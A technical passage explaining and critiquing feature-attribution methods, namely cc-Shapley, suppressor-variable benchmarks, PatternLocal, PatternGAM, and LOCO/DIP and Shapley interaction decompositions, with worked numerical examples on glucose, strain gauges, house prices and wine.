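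Martin and Haufe compare this with several earlier methods that also use causal diagrams. The scores below are for Ben and the linear model, using the best linear prediction from each set of features.

| Method | Glucose | Carbohydrates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | +0.23 | −0.34 | −0.10 |
| Conditional Shapley | +0.04 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Causal Shapley | +0.07 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
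| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| cc-Shapley | +0.04 | 0 | +0.04 |

Causal Shapley values measure how setting the features changes the model's output, so carbohydrates still get a share. The do-Shapley method measures how setting them changes the disease itself. Neither feature causes diabetes, so both score zero. Asymmetric Shapley values add causes before their effects, so carbohydrates come first and contribute nothing, and glucose gets the whole difference of −0.10. Anna's scores would be the same, so this method gives the clearest explanation of the two patients.

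Martin and Haufe object that asymmetric values are inconsistent when one feature affects another. If diabetes raises glucose and high glucose makes people thirsty, thirst gets a score of zero, because glucose comes first and thirst then adds nothing. But if a feature affects glucose and glucose affects the disease, that feature gets credit. cc-Shapley gives thirst some credit, because the score always includes the feature's own association with the target.

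However, cc-Shapley scores no longer add up to the prediction. Ben's total is +0.04, although his predicted risk is 0.10 below average. The total is positive because half of the score is based on glucose alone, without correcting for breakfast. Using exact probabilities instead of linear predictions gives glucose a score of −0.075, which has the right sign but is only half of the actual 0.15 change from the average. The method is therefore better suited to finding features that are informative about a disease than to explaining why a patient got a particular result.

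### A hallway light and an encrypted message

On the ±1 product, cc-Shapley gives each feature a score of ½ when both are +1, provided that the two features are causes of the target. An example is a hallway light with a switch at each end, where flipping either switch always changes the light. This is an advantage over the strict statistical association property. (A proof in the paper shows that cc-Shapley has that property, but only if the data are faithful to the causal diagram, and the product violates faithfulness.)

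But the same data can come from a different causal structure. Suppose $y$ is one bit of a secret message, $x_1$ is a random key, and $x_2 = x_1 \cdot y$ is the encrypted bit. Multiplying both sides by $x_1$ gives $y = x_1 \cdot x_2$, as before. Neither the key nor the encrypted bit predicts the message bit alone, but together they determine it. Each combination of values is as frequent as in the light example, so the best model is also the same.

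| | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway light: both switches affect the light | ½ | ½ |
| Encrypted message: the key and the message affect the encrypted bit | 0 | ½ |

In the second case $x_2$ is a collider and the key is a suppressor, so cc-Shapley gives the key no credit. No amount of data on these three variables could show which row applies. This supports the claim that telling suppressors apart from other features takes causal knowledge. It also means that a mistake in the diagram can change the scores without any sign in the data or the predictions.

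### Results with a known or estimated diagram

Sometimes an algorithm can recover the diagram from the data. Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and used the DirectLiNGAM algorithm to find the arrows. They compared one feature's coefficient with and without a second feature included. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, while setting its value left the coefficient almost the same. DirectLiNGAM requires linear relations and noise that does not follow a bell curve, conditions that the simulated data met but real data may not.

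In another simulation, a higher body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, from 12 percent at an index of 25 to 27 percent at 35. It also directly raises two measures of blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values make a high index look protective because it partly explains high blood sugar, as Ben's breakfast does. Reversing the direction of a real risk factor is a more dangerous error than giving credit to an irrelevant feature. With cc-Shapley, the index correctly has a positive association with diabetes.

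The paper's only real data set contains measurements of proteins in cells, published by Sachs and colleagues in 2005, with each protein's measurements grouped into three levels. The task was to predict PKA's level from seven other proteins. For Jnk, both the ordinary Shapley values and the cc-Shapley values resembled its association with PKA on its own. PKC alone has a slight positive association with PKA, but its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative. Many high levels of P38 also got negative values. The cc-Shapley values were closer to the one-feature associations, and PKC's were slightly positive.

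The diagram offers a plausible explanation, since several colliders lie between PKC and PKA. But the result is weak evidence that the new scores are better, because nobody knows the correct importance of these proteins. Agreement with one-feature associations can't prove that the scores are better, since Martin and Haufe argue that such associations are not enough. They also calculated the scores on cells simulated from a fitted causal model, so any error in the published diagram would affect the results.

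Computation is a further limitation, because each additional feature doubles the number of possible contexts and each context requires two fitted models. The diagram must also include every hidden variable that affects several of the others, which is rarely possible to guarantee outside a simulation.

### Correcting the glucose reading first

A simpler solution in the breakfast example is to change the features instead of the explanation method. Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting a model in terms of independent factors. If the hospital replaces glucose with corrected glucose, $G - 0.4C$, the new column is independent of carbohydrates, whose coefficient becomes zero. Marginal and conditional Shapley values then agree for both Anna and Ben, with −0.10 for corrected glucose and 0 for carbohydrates. The explanation is additive, describes what the model does, and gives no credit to an unrelated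 feature.

The ±1 product has no such two-column solution, because its features are already independent. An analyst would have to replace them with a single column containing their product.

We also need to know which column to correct. Instead of correcting glucose, we could keep it as it is and subtract from carbohydrates whatever a linear regression on glucose predicts. The resulting two columns are also uncorrelated, and a linear model makes the same predictions from them, but Ben's scores would be +0.18 for glucose and −0.28 for the corrected carbohydrates. We can't tell from correlations alone which version is better. We correct glucose because breakfast raises blood sugar, while Ben's blood sugar did not determine what he had for breakfast.

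## Tests of explanation methods on data with planted suppressors

We know that breakfast size is a suppressor in the diabetes example only because we started from an equation for glucose. We have no such equation for real patients, so we can't check an explanation of their data against the truth. Researchers therefore test explanation methods on artificial data, where they decide which features contain the signal and which contain only noise.

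### A benchmark with 64 pixels

Wilming and colleagues generated images of 8 × 8 pixels in two classes. The layout is that of the simulated EEG grid, with the signal in the upper left and lower left corners and a disturbance in the upper left and upper right. Each image $x$ is a weighted sum of three parts:

$$x = \lambda_1 a\,y + \lambda_2 d\,\rho + \lambda_3 \eta$$

The class $y$ is +1 or −1, $a$ is the map of the signal, and $d$ is the map of the disturbance. The disturbance's strength $\rho$ varies randomly from image to image, and $\eta$ is background noise correlated across pixels. The pixels in the upper right corner act as suppressors.

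For each of five signal strengths, they generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers, which were nearly perfect at the highest strength. They compared the absolute scores from each explanation method with the true map, in which only pixels with signal count as important. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a random pixel with signal gets a higher score than a random pixel without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second measure is the share of the highest scores that belong to pixels with signal. It allows for classifiers that use only part of the signal, since an explanation shouldn't have to highlight pixels that the classifier ignores.

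LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time, never got much above an AUROC of 0.6, however strong the signal was. SHAP, run with an option that accounts for correlated features, did moderately well, as did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the inputs. Permutation importance and LRP gave higher scores to the upper right corner, which contains no signal, than to the lower left, which contains signal and no disturbance.

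The methods that came close to a perfect score were the linear pattern, its extensions to neural networks (PatternNet and PatternAttribution), and FIRM, which measures how much the model's average output varies with one feature. All of them use the covariance between the features and the output. They did well partly because the benchmark defines importance as association with the class, which is nearly what a pattern measures for a linear model. The poor results of the other methods are more informative, because many people read their scores as if they showed association.

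The signal was also in the same place in every image. A method could therefore score well on individual images by returning the same map for all of them, and PatternNet and PatternAttribution nearly did this. Their maps for individual images closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the images.

In a harder version, Wilming and colleagues removed the signal from the lower left corner, so the classifier had to rely more on subtracting the disturbance. The share of correct pixels among the highest scores fell considerably for the methods already susceptible to suppressors.

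### What each method gives the suppressor

With only two features, we can calculate the scores exactly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyze a model in which $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and

$$x_1 = y + \eta_1 \qquad\quad x_2 = \eta_2$$

The noise terms are normally distributed with variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ and correlation $c$. The best classifier computes $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts +1 if the result is positive. With the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1, they are

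$$w_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (cs_1/s_2)^2}} \qquad\quad w_2 = -\frac{cs_1}{s_2}\,w_1$$

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's. Including the suppressor raises the accuracy from 87 to 97 percent.

Some methods explain one input at a time, so we also need an example input. Suppose $y = 1$ and both noise terms are −0.8, which gives $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = -0.8$. The output is 0.71, so the classifier correctly predicts +1. We recalculated the scores in the table from the definitions because several of the printed formulas contain errors.

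| Method | What it measures | Informative feature | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | change in output per unit of the feature | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| LIME | weights of a linear model fitted near the input | proportional to 0.70 | proportional to −0.71 |
| Partial dependence | slope of the average output when we set the feature | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Permutation importance | increase in squared error after shuffling | 1.91 | 0.51 |
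| Marginal SHAP | share of this output | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Conditional SHAP | share of this output | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | share of this output, starting from zero | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Counterfactual | smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Pattern | covariance with the output | 0.91 | 0 |
| FIRM | standard deviation of the average output given the feature | 0.68 | 0 |

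Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients attribute 80 percent of the output for this input to the suppressor. According to the counterfactual explanation, the prediction would change if both features moved by about 0.5. That is true of the classifier, but a reader could easily conclude that changing the suppressor would help change the outcome.

For permutation importance, the scores in terms of the weights are

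$$e_1 = 2w_1 + 2w_1^2c^2s_1^2 \qquad\quad e_2 = 2w_1^2c^2s_1^2$$

The suppressor's score depends on how much noise it removes, but is always lower than the informative feature's because $e_1$ contains the extra term $2w_1$. This ordering isn't guaranteed with more features, as the 64-pixel benchmark shows.

Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input. In a linear model, the gradient for feature $j$ is $w_j$ everywhere on that line, so the score is

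$$e_j = (x_j - x_j')\int_0^1 w_j\,dt = w_j\,(x_j - x_j')$$

The paper instead prints a formula with the squares of $x_j$ and $x_j'$. In the example, the scores from this formula would add up to −0.21, but integrated gradients should add up to the change in output, 0.71. The paper's conclusion still holds, since the suppressor gets a nonzero score unless its value equals the baseline.

Wilming and colleagues also list the Shapley division of $R^2$ among the methods that give the suppressor zero, but that result depends on a shortcut. They write $R^2$ as a sum of each feature's weight times its correlation with the target, and keep the weights of the two-feature model when they remove a feature. The suppressor's correlation is zero, so its term is zero too. With refitting, $R^2$ is 0.56 for the informative feature alone and 0.78 for both. The Shapley rule then gives the suppressor half of the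 gain, or 0.11. (The paper's own formula for refitted models gives −0.11, which can't be right, because adding a feature never lowers the $R^2$ of the best prediction.)

The calculation also casts doubt on a popular test of explanations, which removes the features with high scores and measures how much the model's error grows. Setting the suppressor's weight to zero raises the squared error by 0.25, so highlighting the suppressor raises an explanation's score on this test, but would lower it on the 64-pixel benchmark.

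### Shapes on a noisy background

Most people use explanation methods on nonlinear models, where there is no simple formula for the scores. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, created a larger benchmark for such models, with 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels per data set. The images contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks like those in the game Tetris, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

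- In the linear task, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right.
- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes, but they multiply the background instead of being added to it.
- In the rigid task, the shape can be anywhere in the image and rotated by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each either lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two match.

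With white noise, each background pixel varies independently. Smoothing the noise makes neighboring pixels similar, so the pixels around a shape become suppressors that a network can use to estimate the noise inside it. A third set of backgrounds consists of ordinary photographs.

Clark and colleagues applied 16 explanation methods to three types of classifier. They measured the share of total importance that fell on the shapes, and the earth mover's distance, which is how far the importance would have to move across the image to match the shapes.

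Explanations were usually worse on smooth backgrounds than on white noise, most clearly in the rigid task. However, the signal strength also differed, because Clark and colleagues chose it separately for each background to make the classifiers accurate enough. In the rigid task, it was 0.575 with white noise and 0.375 with smooth noise, so the shapes were fainter where the explanations were worse.

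A later experiment in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* avoids this problem by keeping the signal strength of an XOR task fixed at 0.2 while gradually replacing white noise with smooth noise. The established methods still got worse, which is better evidence that suppressors are responsible.

No method was best across all the XAI-TRIS tasks. PatternNet was nearly perfect in the 64-pixel benchmark but did much worse in most of the nonlinear tasks, especially when the shape moved. It did best in the XOR task, where both shapes are always present in the same places. Explanations could also differ greatly between classifiers with similar accuracy.

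On smooth backgrounds, a Laplace filter beat nearly every explanation method in the rigid and XOR tasks, even though it simply highlights edges in an image and doesn't use the classifier. It works well there because only the shapes have sharp outlines. A high score on these images is therefore weak evidence that a method identifies what the classifier uses.

### PatternLocal

PatternLocal, the method proposed in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions*, applies the weight-to-pattern conversion separately to each prediction:

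1. Fit a linear model to the classifier's behavior near the input, for example with LIME. This gives a list of local weights $w$.
2. Take real examples from the training data and give more influence to those that are close to the input.
3. Calculate the local model's output, $\tilde y = w^{\top}x$, for each of these examples.
4. Regress each feature on this output. With a penalty $\lambda$ that keeps the results stable, the score of feature $j$ is

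$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

The paper demonstrates the method on an example that combines an interaction with shared noise:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d \qquad x_3 = d \qquad y = \mathrm{sign}(s_1s_2)$$

A perfect classifier recovers both signals and takes the sign of their product, $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. Its local weights are proportional to $(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$. If $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$, they are −1, 1 and 2, so the suppressor $x_3$ gets twice the absolute weight of either informative feature. Multiplying the weights by the features' covariance matrix gives scores of −1, 1 and 0.

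But the proof that $x_3$ always gets zero uses the covariances of the whole data set, and step 2 changes them. Suppose $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ are normally distributed with variance 1, and the influence of an example falls off as a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$. The suppressor's score, relative to that of either informative feature, is then

$$\frac{2}{1 + \tau^2}$$

With $\tau = 1$, the suppressor still looks as important as each informative feature, but with $\tau = 3$ its score is a fifth of theirs. The conversion has almost no effect in a very small neighborhood. The method therefore needs a neighborhood wide enough to show how the features share noise, but widening it makes the explanation less local.

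On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in the XOR task and in the rigid task with white noise. In the rigid task with smooth noise, it beat the other explanation methods but did no better than the edge filters. In the experiment with a fixed signal strength, its performance remained stable when smooth noise replaced white noise.

These gains are probably larger than users would see in practice. The researchers chose each method's settings by comparing its explanations with the true maps on separate images, which users can't do when the true maps are unknown. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, LIME had one, and several other methods had none.

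The paper also tested PatternLocal on real brain scans with artificial lesions, where the network had to tell round lesions from irregular ones. PatternLocal and LIME scored patches of neighboring pixels instead of single pixels. Lower values are better for both measures in the table.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Importance outside lesions, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Importance outside lesions, scores above 0.9 |
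|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

When all scores count, PatternLocal is barely better than LIME and worse than every other method tested. The paper argues that people mainly look at the most important patches, and PatternLocal has the lowest distance above a threshold of 0.9. Even then, 83 percent of its importance lies outside the lesions, compared with 54 percent for integrated gradients, though that figure varies greatly from scan to scan. The coarse patches explain part of the error, because a patch that contains a lesion usually contains healthy tissue too.

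PatternLocal also needs training data similar to the input, with the same features in the same places. That is a reasonable requirement for brain scans taken from a standard angle, but not for holiday photographs. The published version adds a test on EEG recordings of imagined movement and describes the explanations as physiologically plausible, but plausibility is weaker evidence than a comparison with a known truth.

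### PatternGAM

An additive model can have the same problem, though many people consider it easy to interpret. It gives each feature a curve, and analysts often read a rising curve as a sign that the feature goes with higher risk. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* that a curve can also rise or fall because the model is subtracting noise.

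Their method, PatternGAM, treats the output of each curve as a new feature and calculates its pattern. If $f_i(x_i)$ is the curve for feature $i$ and $F$ is the sum of all the curves, the pattern is

$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f_i(x_i),\, F\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

In the breakfast example, the curves are straight lines, with slopes of 0.0168 for glucose and −0.0067 for carbohydrates. The sum doesn't vary with breakfast size, so carbohydrates have a pattern of 0, and glucose has a pattern of 1.

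Because different curves can have very different scales, the patterns are hard to compare directly. PatternGAM therefore fits a separate logistic regression for each feature, with the output of its curve as the only input, and draws a corrected curve:

$$f_i^{\text{corrected}}(x_i) = b_i\,f_i(x_i) + d_i$$

For a classical suppressor, the coefficient $b_i$ is close to zero and the corrected curve is flat. For a negative suppressor, $b_i$ is negative and turns the curve upside down, so that it matches the feature's own association with the outcome.

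PatternGAM's correction can only stretch, flatten or flip a feature's curve. Suppose a disease is most common among the very young and the very old, but the model uses age mainly as a straight line to adjust for blood pressure. That line could be uncorrelated with the disease, and PatternGAM would then show a flat curve for age even though age is associated with the disease.

Interactions need separate treatment because neither feature of the ±1 product has a useful curve of its own. An additive model can include a term for a pair of features, and the pattern formula also works for such a term. If the model's only term is $x_1 \cdot x_2$, its pattern is 1, so the credit goes to the pair and does not have to be divided between the two features.

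Clark and colleagues report significant improvements over popular methods on XAI-TRIS, using a version of the earth mover's distance that doesn't penalize missed pixels. They also applied PatternGAM to predictions of death from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Some features predicted death on their own but had little influence in the full model. Others had no association with death, or had an association in the opposite direction to their original curve. We can't tell whether the corrected curves are right on real data, but a large difference between a feature's original and corrected curves is a useful warning that the original reflects the other features in the model.

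### Removing the correlations first

If correlated features cause the trouble, an obvious remedy is to remove the correlations before training. Whitening does this by replacing the features with uncorrelated combinations of them, each with a variance of 1. The ML Anthology lists a 2024 workshop paper, *The Effect of Whitening on Explanation Performance*, by Clark, Karastoyanov, Wilming and Haufe.

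There are many ways to whiten the same data, and the choice matters a lot in the two-feature problem. The table gives the least-squares weights of the whitened features for three kinds of whitening, all with the same $R^2$ of 0.78.

| Whitening | New feature 1 | New feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the suppressor and subtract its influence from the informative feature | 0.88 | 0 |
| Keep the informative feature and subtract its influence from the suppressor | 0.75 | −0.47 |
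| Change both features as little as possible | 0.82 | −0.32 |

Only the first version gives the suppressor a weight of zero. As with the corrected glucose reading, this requires us to know in advance which feature is the suppressor. The version that changes both features as little as possible needs no such knowledge, but it only reduces the suppressor's weight. (Without whitening, the weights are 1.04 and −0.56 after scaling each feature to a variance of 1.)

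### Watermarks on cats and dogs

An explanation can also highlight a feature because it stands out visually. In *Feature salience - not task-informativeness - drives machine learning model explanations* (2026), Clark and colleagues trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, some with a watermark. In one training set, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it was uninformative. A third set had no watermarks.

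When the test photographs had watermarks, the explanations for all three kinds of network assigned significant importance to the watermark. People use such explanations to detect models that rely on shortcuts. But a bright patch over a watermark doesn't prove that the network learned to rely on it, because the same patch appears for a network that never saw a watermark in training.

The score may still describe the network correctly, since an unfamiliar watermark can change the output. We could check this by adding and removing watermarks and comparing the predictions. The result also makes the success of the Laplace filter less surprising. In the XAI-TRIS tasks where the informative shapes are also the most eye-catching objects, a method can do well by highlighting whatever stands out.

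### Do the benchmarks define away joint effects?

These benchmarks count any importance given to a suppressor as a mistake, even though using the suppressor in the two-feature problem cuts the classifier's error rate from 13 to 3 percent. Wilming and colleagues accept that measures of influence can help with debugging, so their results matter most to people who use importance scores to learn about the world.

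The definition in the 64-pixel benchmark also excludes features with a real effect, which is a more serious problem. The review session adds two points to the exam result of every student who attends, but its marginal association is zero, so the benchmark would count it as unimportant. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that effects can cancel but call such situations "rather irrelevant in practice". They suggest keeping only features that have a detectable association with the target and also get a high score from a conventional method. Near cancellation is harder to dismiss, because with a few hundred rows that rule could easily discard both strain gauges.

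XAI-TRIS handles interactions differently. In the XOR task, each shape is lighter or darker equally often in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. The paper nevertheless counts every pixel in the shapes as important. This departs from the earlier definition based on association, although the paper says the two agree. The choice is still sensible because the shapes do determine the class. The benchmark gives explanation methods credit for highlighting pixels that interact, but not pixels that only help remove noise. Its designers can separate the two only because they know how they made the images.

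Wilming and colleagues acknowledge in their two-feature analysis that real suppressors are unlikely to be completely unrelated to the target, and that it is unclear what score a feature with a trace of signal should get. The 64-pixel study doesn't claim that its figures apply elsewhere, and recommends that researchers simulate data that resemble their own. Clark and colleagues say that a benchmark like theirs could be too strict and lead people to reject a method that is good enough for its purpose.

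## House prices from longitude and latitude

In real data, unlike in simulated images, we have to infer whether features interact or share noise. House prices are a good test because longitude and latitude each predict price poorly alone but together give a house's exact location.

Two invented states show how differently the coordinates can work together. Suppose a long, narrow state has a straight coast running from northwest to southeast, roughly like California's, and prices depend only on the distance from the sea. Write $s$ for this distance and $t$ for the position along the coast. In suitable units, the coordinates are

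$$\text{east} = \tfrac{s}{2} - t \qquad\quad \text{north} = \tfrac{s}{2} + t$$

Either coordinate alone mostly reflects $t$, which does not affect the price, but their sum is exactly $s$. This is the same structure as the two strain gauges, with one sign reversed. The coordinates do not interact, since moving a house a mile east changes its price by the same amount at every latitude.

Suppose a square state has expensive cities in the northeast and southwest and cheap countryside in the other two quarters. Moving east raises the price in the north and lowers it in the south. If we code each coordinate as ±1, the price is their product. This is a pure interaction, with no shared noise to remove.

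### Leave-one-covariate-out importance

Leaving out longitude and refitting the model loses nearly all the explained variance in both invented states, so the leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) score can't distinguish them. It helps to split the score into two parts. If $D$ is the set of all features, the score of feature $j$ is

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = R^2(D) - R^2(D \setminus j) = R^2(j) + \underbrace{R^2(D) - R^2(j) - R^2(D \setminus j)}_{\text{joint gain}}$$

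The joint gain is positive if the feature and the other features predict more together than the sum of what they predict separately, and negative if they duplicate each other.

### The DIP decomposition

König and colleagues split the joint gain further with a method called DIP ("disentangling interactions and dependencies"). It compares the best possible prediction $f$ from all the features with the best additive prediction, $g = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$, where $x_1$ is the feature of interest and $x_2$ stands for all the others, which may interact among themselves. The difference $h = f - g$ is the pure interaction.

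The pure interaction averages zero at every value of $x_1$ and at every value of $x_2$, because otherwise a change to $g_1$ or $g_2$ would improve the additive model. It is therefore uncorrelated with both functions, and the variance of the full prediction is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathrm{Var}(g_1) + \mathrm{Var}(g_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1, g_2) + \mathrm{Var}(h)$$

The best prediction from $x_1$ alone is $g_1$ plus whatever $x_1$ reveals about $g_2$. Its variance is

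$$\mathrm{Var}(g_1) + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[g_2 \mid x_1]\bigr) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1, g_2)$$

Subtracting this expression and the matching one for $x_2$ from $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ leaves

$$\text{joint gain} = \mathrm{Var}(h) - \Bigl[\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[g_1 \mid x_2]\bigr) + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[g_2 \mid x_1]\bigr)}_{\text{cross-predictability}} + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1, g_2)\Bigr]$$

All terms are shares of the target's variance. The interaction term can only raise the joint gain, and cross-predictability, which measures how well each side can substitute for the other, can only lower it. The covariance lowers the gain when it is positive and raises it when it is negative, meaning the two contributions tend to push the prediction in opposite directions.

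For the two strain gauges, the model is additive, with $g_1 = x_1$ and $g_2 = -x_2$, so the interaction term is 0. If the signal and the drift follow bell curves, each reading predicts 24.26 of the 25.25 units of variance in the other, so the cross-predictability is 2 × 24.26 = 48.52. Twice the covariance of $g_1$ and $g_2$ is −49.50. The joint gain is therefore 0 − (48.52 − 49.50) = 0.98.

The table compares the sensors with three other examples. König and colleagues also constructed the example in the third row, in which students earn 4 points for doing homework and 4 for studying at least ten hours. Three quarters of the students do both or neither.

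| Features | $R^2$ of each alone | Interaction | Cross-predictability | Twice the covariance | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strain gauges | 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 48.52 | −49.50 | 0.98 |
| Homework, review session | 0.75, 0 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.67 | 0.25 |
| Homework, ten hours of study | 0.75, 0.75 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.50 |
| Two ±1 features, target is their product | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

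The joint $R^2$ is 1 in every row. DIP distinguishes the product example from the sensor example, but not the sensor example from the review session example, where the second feature has a real effect of its own.

The sensors' two large terms mostly reflect the drift, so only their sum is informative here. If the variance of the drift rises from 25 to 2,500, the terms become about 4,998.5 and −4,999.5, while the joint gain stays near 1.

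A high correlation between features doesn't always hide a signal, either. In another of König and colleagues' examples, two features are two-digit numbers with the same first digit and independent second digits, and the target is the sum of the second digits. The features have a correlation of 0.99, but a flexible model can extract the second digit from each number separately, so each feature alone has an $R^2$ of 0.5 and the joint gain is 0. Shared noise hides a signal only when a model can't remove the noise using one feature alone.

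### An interaction hidden by redundancy

The joint gain can also be zero when the features both interact and overlap. König and colleagues compare two targets:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 \qquad\quad y = x_1 + x_2 + \sqrt{6}\,x_1x_2$$

In both cases, the features are normally distributed with a variance of 1. They are independent when the target is the simple sum and have a correlation of 0.5 when the target includes the product. For either target, each feature alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.5, and the two together give an $R^2$ of 1.

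For the target with the product, the interaction adds 0.26 to the joint gain, cross-predictability removes 0.07, and the covariance removes 0.19, so the three terms sum to zero. Any importance score that uses only the $R^2$ of subsets, including LOCO and the Shapley division of $R^2$, is identical for the two targets.

The product term accounts for 71 percent of the target's variance, but only 26 percent of the variance is pure interaction. When the features correlate positively, $x_1x_2$ tends to be large whenever $x_1^2$ or $x_2^2$ is large, so a sum of separate curves in $x_1$ and $x_2$ can reproduce most of the product term.

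### California houses and a wine data set

König and colleagues applied DIP to 20,433 districts in California, with the median house price in 1990 as the target. Longitude and latitude had the highest LOCO scores, which came mostly from interaction. Ocean proximity and income had low scores even though both were useful alone, because the other features could largely replace them. For example, a district's coordinates determine how far it is from the sea.

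DIP estimates the interaction by subtracting the $R^2$ of a fitted additive model from that of a fitted full model, both measured on new data. If the additive model is poorly fitted, DIP will count the resulting loss in $R^2$ as interaction. For the housing data, König and colleagues used a form of gradient boosting, which can be slow to learn a difference between strongly correlated features. If boosting stopped at an $R^2$ of 0.5 on the two strain gauges while the full model reached 1, DIP would give an interaction of 0.5 where there is none. California's diagonal coast makes longitude and latitude correlated, which could cause a milder version of this error. Repeating the analysis with a different kind of additive model, such as one built from smooth curves, would help check for it.

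Much of the interaction is probably still real, since expensive houses cluster around particular cities. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* also found interactions in six kinds of California house price model, including a neural network and a support vector machine. The interactions were active for 78 to 90 percent of the feature-prediction pairs tested.

The other data set contains 6,496 wines with a quality score and ten chemical measurements. Density and residual sugar had the highest LOCO scores, but sugar had little predictive power alone. According to DIP, sugar's score came mainly from its dependence on the other features, with a negative covariance as in the strain gauges. Citric acid was one of the best single predictors but had a LOCO score near zero because it overlapped with features such as volatile acidity.

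Density and sugar show negative suppression as predictors of wine quality. Quality has a correlation of −0.30 with density and −0.03 with sugar, and density and sugar correlate at 0.55. Among wines of similar density, however, the correlation between sugar and quality averages +0.17. The formula for two features gives standardized coefficients of −0.41 for density and +0.19 for sugar. The joint $R^2$ is 0.116, while the separate $R^2$ values sum to 0.091.

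König and colleagues conclude that sugar and density have opposing effects on quality. But DIP would give the same numbers if sugar had no effect on quality and only corrected the density reading. Sugar makes wine denser and alcohol makes it less dense, so density is a better measure of alcohol once the model accounts for sugar.

### Interaction scores for pairs of features

Shapley interaction scores give each pair of features a number for a single prediction. If $v(S)$ is again the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, the score for features $i$ and $j$ is

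$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \not\ni i,j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket measures how much the effect of adding $i$ changes when $j$ is already known. The fraction in front makes the sum a weighted average over the possible sets of other features.

With marginal fill-in, this score is zero for every pair in an additive model. If $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, then adding feature $i$ to any set $S$ changes the output by

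$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = f_i(x_i) - E[f_i(X_i)]$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $S$, so the bracket is always zero. The strain gauges, the depot and the breakfast model therefore all have interaction scores of exactly zero, although none of them predicts well without both features. These scores describe the formula correctly, but anyone who uses them to find features that are useful only together will miss shared noise.

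Conditional fill-in does detect it. Suppose the sensors read 5.5 and 4.5, so the model predicts a signal of 1. The expected signal is 0.11 given only sensor 1 and −0.09 given only sensor 2, so the pair score is 1 − 0.11 + 0.09 = 0.98. But the product of two independent ±1 features has a score of 1 when both are +1, so a high conditional score doesn't identify the mechanism either. Computing both scores is more useful, because if the marginal score is zero and the conditional score isn't, the joint effect comes from dependence between the features.

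### Three-way parity

Interactions among three features create a different problem for pair scores. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be independent fair coin tosses coded as 0 or 1, and let $y$ be their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. If you know only two of the tosses, $y$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but all three together determine it. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses parity to compare several kinds of interaction score.

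With a perfect model, $v(S)$ is ½ unless $S$ contains all three features, when it is 0 or 1. To score the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$, we average the bracket over two equally weighted cases. If $x_3$ is unknown, the bracket is ½ − ½ − ½ + ½ = 0. If $x_3$ is known, the bracket is $y - ½$, which is +½ or −½. Each pair therefore scores +¼ when $y$ is 1 and −¼ when $y$ is 0. No pair has any joint effect without the third feature, though a reader could easily mistake these scores for three separate pairwise interactions.

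If the software also computes scores for triples, other versions, such as Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, give every pair a score of zero and the triple the whole ±½. This result is sensible, but someone who looks only at the pairs will miss the interaction. If the software stops at pairs, Shapley–Taylor divides the ±½ equally and gives each pair ±⅙.

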